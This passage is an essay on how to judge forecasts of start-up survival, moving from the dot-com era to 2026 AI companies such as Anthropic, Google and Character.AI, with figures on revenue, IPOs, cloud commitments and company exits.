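One company's fate is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but the forecasts people quote are the ones about Amazon. If a critic gives each of 100 start-ups a 70% chance of failing and 70 fail, the critic's Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. If one of the 30 survivors is Amazon, the score on that forecast alone is 0.49, and the critic looks unskilled to anyone who sees only that forecast.

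The forecasts people remember are a biased sample, because successful founders have a reason to repeat the ones that were wrong about them. In 2018 Bezos was still repeating "Amazon. Toast.", and in 2021, when he topped the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, he posted the "Amazon.bomb" cover on Twitter, as TheWrap reported. The founders of Value America had no such reason to circulate the warnings about their company. If three of the 30 survivors in the example became household names, and people quoted only the forecasts about those three, the critic would seem to have been wrong every time instead of 30% of the time.

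Forecasts about groups of companies avoid this problem if someone checks what happened to every company. The two examples here were wrong mainly in predicting too many failures or predicting them too soon, but many of the companies were in real trouble. We can't tell from this evidence how much memory distorts the pessimists' overall record. That would take forecasts collected before anyone knew which companies would become famous.

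People can also overestimate how often internet start-ups failed, because Pets.com and Webvan are famous for failing. Many believe that about 90% of these start-ups failed and also that the experts who doubted Amazon were fools. But a forecaster who expected about 90% to fail would have had good reason to doubt Amazon.

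## Applying the record to AI companies

People predicting which AI companies will last have often drawn on the earlier contests. Most of their forecasts concern generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images. Some start-ups, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop leading models in competition with Google and other large companies. Many more build products on models that another company runs. The two groups need very different amounts of money, so a forecast about "AI start-ups" could be right for only one of them.

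### The case for the incumbents

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2025; working paper May 2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to generative AI. They asked how easily competitors could copy a model and who held the complementary assets.

MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* forecasts a concentrated market under the control of a few key players. According to a summary by the economist Joshua Gans, the reasoning includes doubt that any developer could keep its technology to itself. Google employees had written in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", and Meta was giving away models that anyone could download. If good models were going to be plentiful, the scarce assets would be training data and "compute", the hardware that trains models and runs them for customers, and a few large companies held most of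 both.

Azoulay and his co-authors suggested that governments might preserve competition by dividing up these assets or helping smaller firms share them. They also thought that freely available models might come to depend on a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against the other incumbents.

An investor's essay, Elad Gil's *AI: Startup Vs Incumbent Value*, took a more hopeful position before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Gil guessed that start-ups had captured 60% to 70% of the value created by the first internet companies, about 20% in mobile phones and almost none in the machine learning of the 2010s. The essay suggests that incumbents won in machine learning for three reasons:

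- The start-ups' technology was better, but not by enough to make customers switch.
- Google, Facebook and other large companies had more data to train on.
- An incumbent could add a mediocre AI feature to a product that people already used.

Gil expected start-ups to take a larger share this time, because the technology was much stronger and anyone could train a model on text from the open web.

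These percentages are guesses about value, not survival. Start-ups could capture 70% of the value even if 99 in 100 closed, provided the survivor became enormous. Gil also invests in AI companies, so the essay is best read as one investor's opinion.

### Gans's reply

Gans agreed that models would be easy to copy and that complementary assets often protect incumbents, the main argument of his book *The Disruption Dilemma*. But he doubted that anyone could tell in advance which assets would matter.

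In the 1990s, many people expected the telephone companies to dominate the internet because they owned the wires into people's homes. Regulators worked to open those networks to competitors. By the time the regulators had largely succeeded, people no longer saw the telephone companies as the winners. Google, which had not existed when the debate began, won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was that people could not find what they wanted. Yahoo and LookSmart had worked on the same problem, but they made money by keeping visitors on their own sites, so they had little reason to send them elsewhere quickly.

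Gans concluded that some company would win the AI economy by solving AI's biggest problem, but that nobody yet knew what that problem was. He thought the winner was unlikely to be an existing AI company.

His example is a good reason not to assume that what is scarce now will stay scarce. But it is a single case, and a technology's "biggest problem" usually becomes clear only after someone has become rich by solving it. The wires may also have mattered less because regulators opened them. If so, the history supports the policy Azoulay and his co-authors recommended as much as it supports Gans.

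### The model developers in late 2026

Neither forecast can be scored strictly, since neither includes a date or defines winning. So far, though, some of the start-ups that develop models have done extremely well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began selling them in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives its revenue from the documents it filed before going public:

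| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, the only quarterly profit among the results it disclosed. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was not cash. The non-cash part came from notes and other contracts that investors could turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

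Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, estimated a share price of $70 to $78. Two days later the company sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

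OpenAI had not yet gone public when Anthropic filed for its IPO (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese start-ups that develop AI models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *AI开始挤泡沫*, from the technology site 钛媒体, reports that Zhipu was worth more than HK$1 trillion at its peak in June, and that both companies' shares had fallen back by July.

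Gil's forecast looks right for this group. The essay put 10% of Google's market value at $130 billion, which implies a total of $1.3 trillion, and Anthropic is now worth more than that. Azoulay and his co-authors correctly expected concentration, but the few companies in control include start-ups.

The incumbents have not lost either. *AI泡沫多空大辩论* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a billion Gemini app users in the third quarter of 2026 and that its cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Alphabet's managers said AI searches were growing quickly but still earned relatively little. If those searches replace more profitable ones, Google will face the kind of cannibalization Igami measured in disk drives.

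Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at about 14% in June and estimated Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. The Amazon estimate may have been too high, because *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. If Google kept its 14% and Amazon reached its cap, the two incumbents would own about a quarter of Anthropic. Such stakes make it harder to divide the gains between start-ups and incumbents the way Gil did for earlier technologies.

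### Renting computers from competitors

The finding that capital raised barely affected dot-coms' survival is a poor guide to companies like Anthropic. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, before it went public. Its share sale then raised about 570 times the average of $143 million that internet companies raised when they joined NASDAQ around 2000, before allowing for inflation. Dot-coms often spent their money on advertising, but Anthropic needs computing power to make and sell its product.

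Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, which own the data centres. It has promised to pay them at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*:

| Cloud company | Minimum commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |

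The Amazon agreement runs for ten years from May 2026 and averages $11 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was slightly more than that. If all three commitments were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $27.6 billion a year, or 60% of annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. If revenue fell 40% from that rate, the commitments would take up all of it.

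Renting spared Anthropic the cost of building data centres but left it with much of the risk that demand would fall short. Apple made a similar bargain on a much smaller scale when it promised to buy a set number of printer parts from Canon.

All three suppliers also compete with Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, and that Google had the right to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. Google can also make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Sales to business customers through the cloud companies' online software marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

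The nearest earlier case is Amdahl, which relied on Fujitsu for money and manufacturing while it competed with IBM. But Fujitsu was helping Amdahl compete with a third company, while Google supplies a company that competes with Google's own Gemini. If supply ran short, Google would have to choose between its own models and its customer's.

Google and Amazon have good reasons not to drive Anthropic out of business, since they would lose a huge customer and much of their investment. They have little formal control over the company. Its non-voting shares belong mainly to what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners", while its founders and an independent trust hold most of the voting power. Google and Amazon's influence comes from providing computing capacity, funding and access to customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were increasing their spending by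 at least 40% a year, but warned that the figure might be lower without Google and Amazon.

An incumbent with its own data centres can also outspend any start-up. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend more in nine months than Anthropic had raised in total as a private company. General Electric and RCA were rich too, but they gave up on mainframes because the money seemed better spent elsewhere. Google is less likely to give up on AI, because AI threatens its main business, while computers were a sideline for General Electric. Even so, Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more in the third quarter than its operations brought in, and its shares fell 12% in a day.

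### Cheaper models and the value of a lead

The research group Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. If it fell tenfold a year, for example, work that costs $1 today would cost 10 cents in a year and 1 cent in two.

Developing the best model can become more expensive even as using a good-enough model gets cheaper. A company that leads the market has to keep spending, because competitors will soon sell last year's performance for a fraction of the price. Lower prices also help companies that build products on rented models, but they help those companies' competitors just as much.

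Copying does not seem to have destroyed the leaders' advantage, because they appear able to charge much more than the makers of open models, which anyone can download. According to figures from the software organization Mozilla, published by Tech Policy Press, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Other models therefore earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. The comparison is rough, because the leaders' models may be doing harder work and Mozilla campaigns for open software. But it suggests that Azoulay and his co-authors underestimated how much customers would pay for the newest models, even when older ones were easy to match.

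### Building on someone else's model

A company that pays to use another company's AI model in its product needs much less capital than a company that develops its own. It resembles the personal computer makers after 1984, which bought their processors from Intel and entered in large numbers. About 16% of those makers left the market each year.

The comparison with Intel fails because Intel mostly sold parts, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell chatbots and coding tools directly to customers. They can see which products built on their models are popular and make their own versions. A company using their models is therefore in something like Lotus's position against Microsoft. Contract chipmakers such as TSMC avoided this conflict by making only chips that other companies designed.

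In a December 2026 study, the Chinese group Dongcha Beating traced what happened to 914 AI companies. It chose companies it considered important from industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, research reports and databases of failed companies. The study appeared on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) as *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and gained a new understanding of bubbles"). In the table, "absorbed" means that another company bought the firm, merged with it or took over its key people under a licensing deal.

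| Year of exit | Companies that exited | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2009 | 25 | 60% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 35 | 83% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 31 | 77% |
| 2023 onwards | 97 | 70% |

Among generative AI companies that had exited, all six developers of leading models had been absorbed, as had 19 of the 21 companies that sold products rather than leading models. Absorbed companies made up 64% of exits in self-driving cars and 56% in computer vision.

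These are shares of the companies that exited, so they are not survival rates. Of the 914 companies, 188 exited, but the remaining 79% is not a reliable survival rate for AI companies either, because the researchers picked companies for their importance and many of them are young. The high rate of absorption in generative AI may also fall later, since buyers tend to act while a market is booming and other companies close when the money runs out.

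### What happened to Character.AI

Many of the recent absorptions were "reverse acquihires" rather than ordinary acquisitions. In these deals, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its founders and best staff. The start-up continues to exist, so the deal avoids a merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million to Inflection and hired most of its employees. That August, Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI and rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the start-up's founders.

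Character.AI kept running for two more years. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection to sell itself under court supervision. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the service if no suitable buyer appeared, and that it expected the sale to finish by late November or early December. Huxiu reported that Disney offered $20 million, less than 1% of what Google had paid for the licence.

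Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," in a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. These problems do not fit the pattern of an incumbent defeating a start-up by copying its product, although losing its founder to Google probably hurt Character.AI.

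A researcher could record Character.AI as absorbed in 2024 or bankrupt in 2026. The difference may not matter to its early investors, because licence fees in these deals usually repay investors first. Employees who stay and investors who arrive later take more of the risk.

### Too early to tell

Anthropic has been selling its models for less than four years, which is weak evidence that it will last. About half of ordinary American businesses survive five years, and Netscape lost its lead in browsers about four years after its founding. Going public is also weak evidence, since most of the companies in Cockburn and Wagner's study that joined NASDAQ around 2000 had left it by March 2005.

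Today's model developers have also never had to survive a shortage of investment. Huxiu reports that developers of leading models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, in 2025 dollars. Funding for other kinds of AI company has sometimes collapsed. The researchers compared funding for each kind from one year to the next, and it fell by more than half in 14 of 84 cases. Companies selling AI for office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $700 million a year over the next two years.

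Anthropic's share sale may protect it from a similar fall, as the bond issue of February 2000 protected Amazon. But Amazon could cut its spending when investors lost interest. If that happened to Anthropic, it would still owe its cloud suppliers the minimum payments, and its agreement with Amazon lasts until April 2036.
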